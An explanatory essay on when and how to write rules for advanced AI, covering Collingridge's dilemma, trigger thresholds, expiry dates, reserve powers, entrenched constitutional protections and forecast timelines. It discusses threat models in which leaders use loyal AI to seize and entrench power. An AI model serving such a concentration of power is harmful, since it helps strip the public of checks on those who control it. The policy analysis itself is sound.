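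Someone who already runs a government or an AI company might be able to seize more power before superintelligence arrives, using a weaker AI. Superintelligence would then belong to the people who had seized power, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance.

Opportunities to set rules can close early because governments and people adapt more slowly than the technology might advance. A superintelligence might draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to negotiate it, and people cannot learn a new field overnight. The most capable draft bill before Congress would take 18 months to start most of its measures. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, that delay would equal 15 years of change at the usual pace. Bostrom and colleagues point out that legislators may also rush through bad rules. They want governments either to be able to decide very quickly or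 to slow the technology down until governments can keep up.

First arrangements can also last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has changed little in nearly sixty years, and countries are now settling norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. AI could make arrangements last much longer, for instance if a regime saved a copy of a perfectly loyal model and kept replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. This is a reason to get the first rules right, but it doesn't show that people can do so in advance, and a badly drafted constitution could last as long as a good one.

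AI may still help design the rules, because AI that can find faults in a proposed institution may arrive well before AI that could run an economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest preparing for that help now by collecting data, working out which questions to ask, and changing procurement rules that could keep officials from using the best systems. They also want many people to have access. Without broad access, a legislature that waits for AI advice could find out too late that only the president has it.

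### The case against early design

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the government did not finish banning it for cars until 1996. Doctors warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s, so foresight alone was not enough in that case.

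AI's harms seem hard to predict and hard to stop once they appear. Myerson warns that people may discover them only when it is too late to avert them, but also describes current predictions about AI's effects on society as no more than informed speculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the scientific progress of the century after 1925 happening in ten years, and accept that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the resulting problems.

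Rules written early can lock in mistakes. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required somebody to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road and limited its speed to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the rules also applied to the first light petrol cars until Parliament exempted them in 1896. A recent case is less discouraging. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which became the most important kind of AI. Legislators added such rules before they adopted the Act in 2024, and having a draft probably helped them do so sooner.

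Rules written early may also protect existing companies. Firms founded after 2026 might compete with OpenAI or Google in 2035, but they cannot lobby the legislators who write the rules in 2026.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether special rules are necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. That would give existing institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI because of speculative dangers, and they warn that keeping AI away from dangerous users could concentrate it in a few companies.

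Their argument concerns how fast people adopt AI, so rapid progress in the models does not refute it. It is fairly persuasive about shops and hospitals but less reassuring about power, because control can concentrate without wide adoption. A head of government who wants a loyal AI workforce needs only a few ministries and the army to adopt it.

### Rules that leave room to learn

Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct later. Several kinds of rule try to do this:

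| Design | How it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A duty starts when measured concentration passes a set level | Firms stay just below the level, or change what it measures |
| Expiry date | A power or rule ends unless legislators renew it | The holder of power blocks the renewal of a check |
| Reserve power | Officials prepare a measure now and use it only if they need to | A head of government uses it for personal advantage |
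| Protected right to revise | Nobody can abolish the means of changing the other rules | It covers too much, so that mistakes become permanent |

Setting a legal trigger in advance can save a great deal of time. Suppose one developer's AI makes 5% of a country's business purchasing decisions, and its share doubles every year. If legislators start work when the share reaches 20% and need two years to pass a law, the share will be 80% by the time it passes. If an existing law already lets a regulator step in at 10%, and the regulator needs six months, it can act when the share is about 14%. The EU's Digital Markets Act works somewhat like this. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper once it passes certain size thresholds and has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

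Choosing the measure is difficult. A trigger based on market share would never have applied to the software operator that makes decisions for a hundred small bakers. A better trigger would depend on how many decisions one developer's systems make and how quickly customers could replace those systems, but governments do not yet measure either. The AGI clause also shows why the companies concerned should not be able to rewrite the definition by themselves.

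Expiry dates work well for laws that grant power. In 1791 Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter. When it came up for renewal in 1811, the Senate tied, Vice President George Clinton voted against, and the bank closed without its opponents having to pass a law. But an expiry date is dangerous on a rule that restrains somebody powerful, because that person could end the rule just by preventing a vote on renewal. Legislators could therefore let an AI's authority over the electricity grid lapse every few years, but make the powers of the AI's auditor permanent.

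Reserve powers are fast, but heads of government would hold them, and most forecasts of extreme concentration already centre on heads of government. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 limits that danger in ordinary emergencies. Ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days even if it does. A power to take over a dominant AI system would need limits at least as strict, and probably a separate body to decide whether the emergency was real.

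Protecting the ability to revise the rules is the strongest candidate for early work, because it requires the least knowledge of what AI will do. Bostrom and colleagues want rules that can adapt, but also enough continuity to stop wealth and power from shifting drastically. These aims conflict unless some rules stay fixed while others can change. Germany's parliament, for example, has amended the 1949 constitution more than sixty times by the required two-thirds majorities, but no majority may abolish democracy or the division of the country into states. For AI, the fixed part might include elections, independent courts, more than one supplier of the AI that government uses, and a right to take any decision back from an AI. Tax rates and concentration thresholds could stay in ordinary law.

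### How much time is left?

Expected timelines for advanced AI have shortened a lot. In 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues set their example in 2060 because respondents to the survey they used gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. By March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade.

Forecasts in late 2026 still vary widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts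 and found that nearly all had underestimated the pace of progress. That is some reason to lean towards the earlier dates, though forecasters won't necessarily keep erring in the same direction.

Control could become concentrated sooner than any of these dates if somebody uses weaker AI to seize power, or later if robots and factories take a long time to build, so the dates are not forecasts of when that will happen.

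A major law can easily take until the earlier date to apply. The EU's Digital Markets Act took a little over three years from the Commission's proposal to the day gatekeepers had to comply. At that speed, a law proposed in January 2027 would apply from the spring of 2030.

Even Erdil's 20% chance justifies preparing if being unprepared before 2029 would do more than five times as much harm as preparing. Measures that do little harm if nobody needs them meet this condition, such as drafting a reserve power or measuring how many decisions each developer's systems make. The argument is much weaker for giving a new regulator permanent power over every AI model, which could do damage even if superintelligence never came.

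MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the people in office when superintelligence arrives will matter a great deal, and that terms of office last for years. American voters will choose one more president before 2030 and three before 2040.
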